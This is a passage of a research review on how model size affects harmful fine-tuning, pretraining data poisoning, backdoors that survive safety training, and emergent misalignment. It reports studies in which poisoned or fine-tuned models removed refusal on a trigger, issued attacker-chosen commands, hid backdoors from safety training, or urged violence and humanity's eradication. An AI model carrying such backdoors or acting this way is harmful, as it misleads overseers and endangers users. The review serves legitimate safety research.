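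The coefficient for political bias had the opposite sign after five epochs (−0.064, p = 0.024), so size mattered more at the lower rates. This may be because 100 biased examples push models of every size towards the top of the scale, leaving little room for differences between them. Bowen and colleagues treat the whole analysis as exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

If the size effect stays the same as the number of harmful examples falls, it could also come partly from the harmless examples. Earlier work cited in the study found that fine-tuning on ordinary text can itself weaken refusal. The learned score is measured relative to the model before fine-tuning, so it includes any refusal lost by training on thousands of book passages. If larger models lost more refusal in this way, the slope would be higher at every poisoning rate. Fitting a slope to the unpoisoned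 runs alone would show how much of the effect this explains.

### The Gemma 2 exception

Gemma 2's larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour than its smaller ones, the opposite of the trend in the other families. This exception needs a careful test because the researchers noticed it only after seeing the results. Even if all eight families had the same true slope with model size, their estimated slopes would differ by chance, and the lowest would fall about 1.4 standard errors below the true value on average.

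Bowen and colleagues corrected for this with a shrinkage estimate, which pulls each family's slope towards the average of all the families. When the errors for different families are independent, it takes a simple form:

shrunken slope = w × estimated slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + v)

The variance σ² measures how much the true slopes differ between families, and v measures how much chance affects this family's estimate. A noisy estimate has a large v and therefore a small weight w, so it moves most of the way to the average. If an unusual slope remains clearly negative after this adjustment, chance is a less likely explanation.

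The researchers also applied a second correction, a hybrid estimator that accounts directly for having picked out the family with the lowest slope. After five epochs, the two methods gave these results for Gemma 2:

| Dataset | Shrunken slope | Probability that the slope is negative | Hybrid estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | −0.063 | 96.2% | −0.122 (−0.207 to −0.035) |
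| Political bias | −0.141 | Over 99.9% | −0.141 (−0.224 to −0.058) |
| Code backdoor | −0.011 | 63.7% | −0.028 (−0.106 to 0.050) |

The reversal is well supported for political bias and fairly well for harmful answers, but there is little evidence of it for the code backdoor at any stage. The methods' results differ more in the early epochs. After one epoch, the probability of a negative slope for harmful answers was above 99.9% under the shrinkage method, while the hybrid method gave a slope of −0.004 with an interval centred almost on zero.

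Bowen and colleagues suggest that the reversal might be an artefact of distillation. A distilled model might inherit some of its larger teacher's tendency to pick up new behaviour, which would raise the small model's score. Inheritance would explain a flat slope more easily than a negative one, because there is no obvious reason for the student to become more susceptible than its teacher. The explanation is untested, but it could be tested by comparing two small models that differ only in whether they were distilled.

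The reversal may reflect the weakness of the smallest Gemma 2 model more than the robustness of the larger ones. The 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, and it strongly influences the slope because the family has few members. If the larger models are unusually robust, their training might offer other developers a way to protect refusal, but if the smallest is unusually weak, it is only an example of what to avoid.

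Without Gemma 2, the size effect was statistically significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first epoch, where it was marginal. Bowen and colleagues report this result because other developers may not reproduce whatever makes Gemma 2 different. But removing the family with the lowest slope raises the average even if that slope was low partly by chance. The estimates that include Gemma 2 are therefore safer to apply to model families in general, though the true slope could be higher for families that don't share its differences.

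### Willingness and quality of answers

Because the StrongREJECT score combines willingness to answer with the quality of the answer, a large model can have a higher learned score than an equally willing small one. Differences in quality could in principle produce the entire slope. Suppose fine-tuning leads every model to answer 60% of harmful requests, regardless of size, and larger models give better answers:

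| Invented example | 1.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests answered | 60% | 60% |
| Average quality of those answers | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learned score | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The study's slope predicts this difference of 0.24 over the same range, even though both models in the example lost the same share of their refusals. The real gap in quality may be smaller because fine-tuned models imitate the style of their training examples. If those examples are brief or vague, a large model's answers may be too.

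The political-bias score has a similar problem. A judge rates a response from 1 to 5 for how favourable it is to Biden, how specific it is and how persuasive it is. The score, before rescaling and leaving aside its sign, is

(favourability − 3) × (specificity + persuasiveness)

The scores of two extremely hostile responses can therefore differ fivefold. One with the lowest ratings for specificity and persuasiveness gets 2 × 2 = 4, and one with the highest gets 2 × 10 = 20. Larger models are likely to write more persuasively, which would raise their scores even if they were no more biased.

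The published formula for the code backdoor has a more serious fault. It multiplies three terms:

(1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

The vulnerability value is 1 if the code contains the security hole and 0 if not, and quality runs from 1 to 5. Vulnerable code with a quality of 5 gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, the highest possible score, but secure code with a quality of 1 also gets (−0.5) × (−2) = 1. This contradicts the paper's description, in which a useless response scores zero. The formula may be a misprint. If the researchers used it as printed, the scores mean little for the models that write the worst code, probably the small ones, and that is one more reason not to rely on the backdoor slope.

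Bowen and colleagues combine the two qualities because misuse requires a model to be both willing and able to help. Their score is suited to measuring how dangerous a poisoned model becomes, but how often the model still refuses would be a better measure for studying separability. The StrongREJECT judge already marks whether each response is a refusal, so a second regression on those marks would need no further training. A slope in the refusal rate would show that larger models lost more of their refusals, whereas a flat line would mean the published slope came from better answers.

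### One training setup for every size

The researchers used the same learning rate and LoRA rank for every model. The learning rate that works best with LoRA varies with the model and the task, so a shared value may have suited some sizes better than others. If it was too low for the small models, they learned less than they could have, and the study overstates the effect of size. The study understates the effect if the shared rate suited the small models better than the large ones.

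*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on safety training, avoided the problem by tuning the settings for each model in two pairs. The larger model in each pair again had the higher StrongREJECT score after harmful LoRA training, by 0.93 to 0.83 for Llama 3 at 70 and 8 billion parameters and by 0.86 to 0.81 for Qwen3 at 32 and 8 billion. These gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 are smaller than the roughly 0.14 and 0.09 predicted by the slope Bowen and colleagues found. However, two pairs are too few to show that tuning shrinks the effect, and scores this close to the maximum of 1 leave little room for a gap. These comparisons also share the problem of answer quality.

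Because the LoRA rank is fixed, the share of trainable parameters shrinks as models get wider, although Bowen and colleagues argue that LoRA roughly preserves it across models. If the smaller share limited what the larger models could learn, the study would have underestimated the effect of model size. It probably did not limit them, since they had at most 100 harmful examples to learn from.

Full fine-tuning could still give different results. Bowen and colleagues think a substantial difference is unlikely because LoRA often performs about as well. *LoRA Without Regret*, a more recent study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, also found that LoRA performs similarly to full fine-tuning in most situations where developers train a finished model further. However, two methods can teach a task equally well and still differ in how much refusal they remove.

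The slope also can't simply be extended to today's largest open-weight models, because the prediction depends on whether size is measured in total or active parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 22 times as many as the largest model in the study, which would put its predicted score about 0.20 higher than that model's. Counting only its 49 billion active parameters, it is smaller than that model, and its predicted score would be slightly lower. Replications above 72 billion parameters are hard to find, as are replications with full fine-tuning.

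### Harmful learning and learning in general

Even a clear trend in refusal rate across model sizes would not show whether the cause is general learning speed or a particular fragility of refusal. Separating the two requires a benign-learning control, which Bowen and colleagues proposed but did not run. Published studies that include one are hard to find, but a few other results offer indirect evidence.

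The political-bias dataset in the same study offers a comparison, because learning hostility toward a politician is different from losing refusals. Larger models learned more of this hostility too. The slope for harmful answers was 0.023 higher than the slope for political bias, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.026 if the two estimates are independent, so the gap could easily be chance. The two behaviors were also scored on different scales, and safety training may discourage political attacks as well as harmful answers, so political bias is a poor stand-in for a benign habit.

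In tests by Ji and colleagues, the larger models initially lost a trained preference for positive film reviews faster than the smaller ones, just as they did with safe answers. Writing a negative review is not harmful, so this favours a general explanation, whether faster learning or a stronger tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour.

Ji and colleagues also compared training models from aligned to unaligned behaviour with training them the other way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that the move from aligned to unaligned consistently gave a lower training loss. This suggests that safe behaviour is easier to undo than to teach. It would be evidence that large models are especially fragile only if the difference between the two directions grew with model size.

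Some evidence suggests that benign training also has more effect on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted text in pretraining data that made models prefer one named entity over another, then gave every model the same harmless instruction tuning. The planted text affected base models of every size about equally. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The larger models lost more of the unwanted behaviour, as expected if larger models respond more to any further training. However, these models are far smaller than those in the other studies, and a preference between two names is much simpler than refusal.

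Wan and colleagues tracked harmful and ordinary learning side by side, but only in a 3-billion-parameter model. After two epochs, the model's accuracy on normal tasks was only 4.5% lower than after ten, while the poison succeeded 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% after ten. The model therefore learned its ordinary tasks well before it learned the planted association. Wan and colleagues attribute this delay to the poisoned examples being outliers in the data. Repeating both measurements over training at 770 million and 11 billion parameters would show whether the delay shortens as models grow.

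A full control would replace the harmful examples with an equal number that teach a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a question. Because the two behaviours need different scores, the fairest comparison is the number of examples n that a model needs to get halfway from its starting rate to a chosen target rate. For a small and a large model from the same family, the useful figure is a ratio of ratios:

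[n_harmful(small) ÷ n_harmful(large)] ÷ [n_benign(small) ÷ n_benign(large)]

Suppose the small model needs 100 harmful examples and the large one needs 40, a ratio of 2.5. If they also need 100 and 40 benign examples, dividing the harmful ratio by the benign ratio gives 1, and general learning speed accounts for the whole difference. If they need 100 and 80 benign examples, the benign ratio is 1.25 and the result is 2, so refusal is easier to remove from the larger model than we would expect from its learning speed.

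## Poisoned pretraining data and backdoors that survive safety training

Bowen and colleagues used fine-tuning datasets of equal size, so a given share of poison always meant the same number of harmful examples. In pretraining, the same share means more poisoned documents for larger models, because developers train them on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers who compare poisoning across model sizes therefore have to hold constant either the share of poison or the number of poisoned documents, and their conclusion about scale depends on which they choose.

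### Counting poison by share or by number

Planting 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens adds 420,000 tokens to a model's training data, whether the model is small or large.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, at 20 per parameter | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

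If the 250 documents affect both models equally, the larger model is just as hard to poison by number of documents, but about 22 times easier by share of the training data, because a share 22 times smaller has the same effect. If both models instead need the same share, an attacker has to plant 22 times as many documents to affect the larger one, so size offers some protection. The number of documents is the closer match to removal effort because the attacker has to produce them.

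### A near-constant number of documents

The main evidence for counting poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The abstract says the Chinchilla-optimal datasets range from 6 to 260 billion tokens, but 6 billion is the half-sized dataset for the smallest model, whose optimal amount is 12 billion.

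The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of responses, which is a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200.

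For each model size, the required number of poisoned documents lies somewhere between 100 and 250, so the tests can't show that it is exactly constant. One model could need almost 2.5 times as many as another, and the same attacks would still have succeeded. The training curves narrow this range. At any given fraction of training, all the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents, and the backdoor became effective at similar points, most consistently in the runs with 500 documents. The tests could still have missed a modest advantage for either large or small models.

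In the main comparison, larger models are also trained on more clean text. The extra clean text might dilute the poison while larger models learn from fewer examples, and these two effects could cancel out. However, halving or doubling the clean text made little difference in the two smaller models. If dilution is weak, greater sample efficiency has little to offset, so size itself probably has only a small effect on this behaviour. The small, statistically uncertain slope that Bowen and colleagues found for their code backdoor is consistent with this.

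Gibberish is a poor stand-in for a loss of refusal. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas the effect of a backdoor that turns off refusal can't be measured until safety training has taught the model to refuse. The experiment shows how many documents a model needs to learn a new response to an unfamiliar phrase, but not how many would make it comply with harmful requests after safety training.

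The researchers also resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Switching languages is a more specific change than producing gibberish, but it doesn't involve refusal either.

### Backdoors that turn refusal off

A separate set of fine-tuning experiments in the same study did involve refusal. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful questions when a trigger phrase followed them and to refuse otherwise. They mixed these examples with harmless ones in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples, b, mattered far more than the size of the dataset, n. This equation fitted the results:

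success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b))

According to the equation, reaching half of the maximum success rate takes about 15 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 19 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore requires only about 22% more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results.

The poisoned models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. One of them scored 54% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, down from 84% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored only 41%, so the drop probably came from the ordinary training examples rather than the backdoor. These scores are rough because each benchmark had only 100 questions.

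These experiments don't show how model size affects the number of poisoned examples required. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more than Llama, but the details of OpenAI's fine-tuning service aren't public, and the two models may differ in size, training method or learning rate. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, changing only the learning rate moved the number of examples needed for 80% success between 20 and 90. If a developer uses different learning rates for small and large models, the required number could change with size for that reason alone.

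### A theory based on the share of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied a different kind of harm: how much a model's predictions on clean text worsen as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases. In their own pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, whereas the simplest account of poisoning predicts that it should be 2. If poison moves a model's parameters smoothly away from their best values, the distance moved is proportional to ε, and near those values the loss rises with the square of the distance.

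Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponent with a simplified model that they can solve exactly, a linear regression that estimates P weights from D examples, a few of which are extreme. The probability that a clean example's magnitude exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The learner caps the influence of each example at a level τ. A higher cap keeps more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also gives poisoned examples more influence. The best cap balances these effects and depends on how much data there is for each weight.

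If P/D stays fixed as the share of poison shrinks, each weight depends on only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can shift it by about τ. The fraction of weights affected is proportional to ε, so poison adds an error of about ετ². The cap itself adds an error of about τ^(−q). Setting the two equal gives a minimum error proportional to

ε^(q ÷ (q + 2))

If data are abundant, every weight depends on many examples and poison shifts each one by only about ετ. The cap shifts it by about τ^(−(q − 1)). Setting these shifts equal, then squaring to convert a shift into an error, gives

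ε^(2 − 2 ÷ q)

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. The 250 documents make up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model in the table than for the smaller one, so the theory would predict about 4.7 times less damage with the first exponent and 22 times less with the second. Under this theory, a fixed number of documents does less damage as the dataset grows, unless P/D is held constant, in which case the damage stays the same.

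The theory thus suggests that general damage requires a constant share of poisoned documents, but it doesn't predict whether a backdoor requires a constant share or a constant number. Δ doesn't measure backdoors, because a successful one leaves a model's performance on clean text almost unchanged. So 250 documents could teach a model to respond to a rare phrase while having almost no effect on its other predictions.

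The link to real language models is also tentative, because it rests on Halder and colleagues' hypothesis that limited training time acts like the cap in the regression. In their pretraining runs, both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage at a given share of poison, while a larger a means the damage fades faster as that share falls. Whether larger models are more sensitive could therefore depend on how much poison there is.

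### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor planted early in training reaches users only if it survives the later stages. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by inserting vulnerabilities into code, and then gave them standard safety training. According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised safety training removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training against adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing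 it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of each model's data, so every model received the same amount.

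Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They made models produce gibberish, repeat private prompts, or favour particular products and false claims. The fourth, a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. It was the only attack that directly opposed what the safety training taught.

The language-switching experiments with Pythia had a similar outcome. The researchers simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned model to answer in English even when asked in German, which reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. Both results suggest that a planted behaviour is vulnerable to later training that directly contradicts it.

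Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoor success rose steeply with model size. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained that command, using the more effective of two triggers.

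| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.2% | 55.9% | 92.0% |
| After preference tuning | 15.4% | 56.0% | 91.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Range of final results over three runs | 0.5–30.6% | 24.4–83.5% | 87.9–96.7% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the planted association better through later training. However, almost all of the difference between sizes is already present after supervised fine-tuning, and every model keeps more than 90% of the effect from then on. The larger models may have kept more during supervised fine-tuning, or they may have learned the association better during pretraining. Testing the base models can't show which, because they had not yet learned the conversation format in which the researchers looked for the command.

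The trend is also less clear when the number of poisoned documents is fixed and larger models train on more text. In additional runs with the less effective trigger, Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents in datasets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. The final success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each rate comes from a single run, and results vary widely between runs, so these figures neither confirm nor rule out an effect of model size. Planting 250 documents was enough to make base models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish, but it left no detectable backdoor after the later training in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger that the researchers tried.

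*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests the opposite, and it measures learning a behaviour separately from keeping it. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, the poison raised the preference for the planted name by 3.0 percentage points in the 65-million-parameter base model and by 11.2 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter one. After the same harmless instruction tuning, the effects were 1.8 and 2.3 points. The larger model learned a stronger preference but kept only about a fifth of it, while the smaller model kept about three-fifths.

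The two studies may disagree because they tested different types of behaviour. A preference between two names has no trigger, so ordinary instruction tuning may disturb it more easily than a response tied to text that rarely appears in the tuning data. The studies also cover mostly different model sizes.

The way a backdoor is planted can affect whether it survives later fine-tuning as much as model size does. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one type of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only 4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A second type persisted better in larger models, and a third persisted almost completely at every size tested.

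Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference tuning deactivated a backdoor planted during the supervised fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Preference tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in a model of the same size. Some backdoors therefore plausibly persist more in larger models, but this is not an established rule.

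### Whether refusal persists in the same way

If larger models do retain planted behaviours, they might also retain refusal, since safety training plants a behaviour that later training can weaken. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* are the closest parallel because Hubinger and colleagues added them after pretraining, which is also when developers teach refusal. Greater persistence would make refusal harder to remove from larger models, but Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned more from harmful fine-tuning.

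The parallel between backdoors and refusal is weakest when someone deliberately tries to remove refusal. A backdoor can survive ordinary training because the training data rarely contain its trigger, so few examples contradict the planted response, whereas every harmful example in harmful fine-tuning contradicts refusal. Models also learn backdoors planted in pretraining at a different stage from refusal. This could matter because the elasticity argument of Ji and colleagues predicts a pull back towards pretrained behaviour.

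These persistence studies measure what happens to the planted behaviour, usually during training that reinforces refusal or leaves it alone. None of them tests whether larger models keep refusal for longer. To test this directly, researchers could give several sizes of one model family the same safety training, adjusting it until their refusal rates matched. They could then fine-tune one copy of each model on ordinary text and another on harmful answers, and measure what share of its original refusals each copy keeps.

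Larger models might keep more of their refusals than smaller ones when training on ordinary text erodes them by accident, but lose more when someone deliberately removes them by training on harmful answers. Researchers could run the same test without harmful material by taking models trained to refuse mathematics, like those Nikolić and colleagues used, and training them on solutions to the forbidden problems instead of harmful answers.

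## Narrow harmful training and broad misbehaviour across model sizes

Harmful fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that its training data never mentioned. Betley and colleagues discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers.

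Emergent misalignment shows how far the effects of harmful training spread, whereas the slopes that Bowen and colleagues estimated measure how much a model learns of the harmful behaviour in its training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and measured both refusal and broader behaviour. After training on insecure code, the model still refused 98.1% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. Its score on a test of deception fell from 50.0% to 26.9%, and its score on a broader alignment test fell from 90.4% to 77.0%. Because refusal barely changed while other behaviour got much worse, a size trend in emergent misalignment is not necessarily a size trend in separability.

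### Insecure code in models of up to 671 billion parameters

Betley and colleagues reported their main results on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20% of responses were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception, violence and power seeking. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed one of them, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

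They tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). The outcome is the gap between two copies of the same model:

gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

The subtraction removes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models with two random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and called misalignment consistent only if the gap was statistically significant with both. An asterisk in the table marks a significant gap.

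| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 200 (estimate) | – | – | 2.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
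| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were consistently misaligned, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others had a significant positive gap with one seed. All three are base models, which never learned to refuse, so their gap did not come from losing refusal. Across all 13 models, the gap grew with size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012).

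### How much weight the correlation can bear

The averages in the table give a slightly higher correlation than the published one, about 0.79 with parameter count and 0.75 with its logarithm. Most of this correlation comes from the four models with at least 200 billion parameters. Among the other nine, the correlation with the logarithm of size is 0.34, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37). Schreiber and Goldstein say that the very large models drive the result and that differences between model families could explain some of it.

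Two of those four models are versions of the same DeepSeek network, and the size of a third, GPT-4o, is an outside estimate. If GPT-4o had 50 billion parameters instead of the estimated 200 billion, the correlation would drop only from 0.75 to 0.69. The size of GPT-4o's gap is also uncertain, since the drop from 90.4% to 77.0% amounts to 1.34 on a ten-point scale rather than 2.38, but using the lower figure barely changes the correlation. The reversed effect in GPT-OSS-20B was not significant with either seed, and the correlation is almost the same without that model.

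The choice to count total parameters matters more. Both consistently misaligned models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, so both have fewer active parameters than the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. For the 12 open models, switching from total to active parameters lowers the correlation with log size from about 0.74 to 0.58, and the threshold disappears. Schreiber and Goldstein used total parameters because the full set may influence what a model learns in fine-tuning, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

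Even when size is measured in total parameters, the evidence for a threshold at 200 billion is weaker than the evidence for an upward trend. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B, but it did not meet the definition of consistent misalignment because its p-value with one seed was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off. Significance also depends on how many completions the researchers could score, and they discarded those that the judge classed as code. This may be why a gap of 1.34 was not significant in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, while a gap of 1.02 was highly significant in Qwen3-235B.

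Comparisons within model families give the best support for an effect of size. The average gap in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models rises from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. In the Llama 3.1 base models, it rises from 0.07 at 8 billion to 1.53 at 70 billion, although the 0.07 comes from a single seed. The two instruction-tuned Llamas show no such rise, but they belong to different releases. At a fixed size, the model version matters about as much. The two DeepSeek models differ by 1.92 points, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas differ by 1.55.

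Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models with the best alignment scores before training fell furthest after training on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), even after they controlled for size. The starting score did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (r = −0.15, p = 0.50), so even if larger models start out better aligned, that does not seem to explain why they are more fragile. Well-aligned models apparently lose more from any fine-tuning on code, and insecure code adds a similar amount of harm regardless of the starting score. Part of the link between starting score and later fall is also statistical, because a model near the top of the scale has further to fall, and a starting score that is too high by chance makes the fall look larger.

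### Medical advice and truthfulness

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice in place of insecure code. All 12 open models became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters, so the threshold applies only to code. Larger models were again more severely misaligned, and the correlation was stronger than with code (r = 0.90).

That correlation is harder to interpret than the one for code. The alignment test includes questions about human safety and welfare, which overlap with dangerous medical advice, so a model that has merely learned its training material well will score badly on them. Larger models learned more from harmful examples in the experiments of Bowen and colleagues, so some of the 0.90 may reflect better learning of the medical data rather than a wider spread of harm. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common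 falsehoods, is less closely related to the medical data. The correlation with model size on that test was 0.72 (p = 0.009), which is better evidence that the harm spreads further in larger models.

On the same truthfulness test, training on insecure code lowered small models' scores too. Scores fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, including some with the 8-billion-parameter Llamas, compared with seven combinations on the alignment test. Whether there appears to be a minimum model size for the effect therefore depends on which kind of misbehaviour researchers measure.

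### Learning the task before the misbehaviour

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open models during training to see when misalignment appeared. They measured how much of the coding task a model had learned as

task progress = (initial security score − current score) ÷ (initial score − final score)

where the security score falls as the model learns to write vulnerable code. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed with a significant gap, they looked for the latest copy whose gap was not yet significant. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven cases the figure was above 90%, and in the other two it was 75% and 87%. Stopping training early would thus have avoided most of the measured misalignment at little cost to the intended skill.

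Every model trained for the same number of steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task after eight steps and then continued for 32 more. If larger models learn the task sooner, more of their training comes after they have learned it, and this alone could make them look more susceptible. The evidence is mixed, since the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant gap until after step 36. Comparing models at equal task progress instead of equal steps would separate the effect of size from the effect of this extra training.

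Early stopping did not work for medical advice. Misalignment appeared, on average, after 39% of training progress, this time measured by loss, and no model reached 90% before becoming misaligned. The method is also statistically weak, because a gap that is not significant may still exist, and the researchers checked several copies of each model, which made it easier to find one that passed.

Tests with hostile instructions suggest that early stopping prevented the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mostly hid it in Qwen3-235B. When told to be evil, the early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the copy trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained copy. Under several such instructions, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for its secure-code copy and 52%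 to 53% for its fully trained copy.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate copies of the model, so Schreiber and Goldstein slowed the training for GPT-4o. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment gap and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with a similar idea. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no strong runs that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two results could both be true if a model's coding skill levels off while its training loss continues to fall, and the misalignment develops during that later part of training.

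### Models below 70 billion parameters

Studies of smaller models have not found the same trend. Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) covers models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report that its larger models were less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07), although misalignment was rare at every size. Those two figures imply a sample of about nine models, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.91 to 0.06 for the correlation. The result is therefore compatible with no relationship between size and misalignment, but hardly with a strong increase in misalignment as models grow.

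Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure emergent misalignment more carefully. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, which included insecure code, incorrect medical and legal advice, wrong mathematics and flattery. They then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. This removes the overlap that complicates the medical result above. For each behaviour, they calculated

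shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. The broad shift covers all eight behaviours, and the next column covers only requests for dangerous content.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Broad shift | Dangerous-content shift | Capability change (points) | Refusal change (points) |
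|---|---|---|---|---|---|
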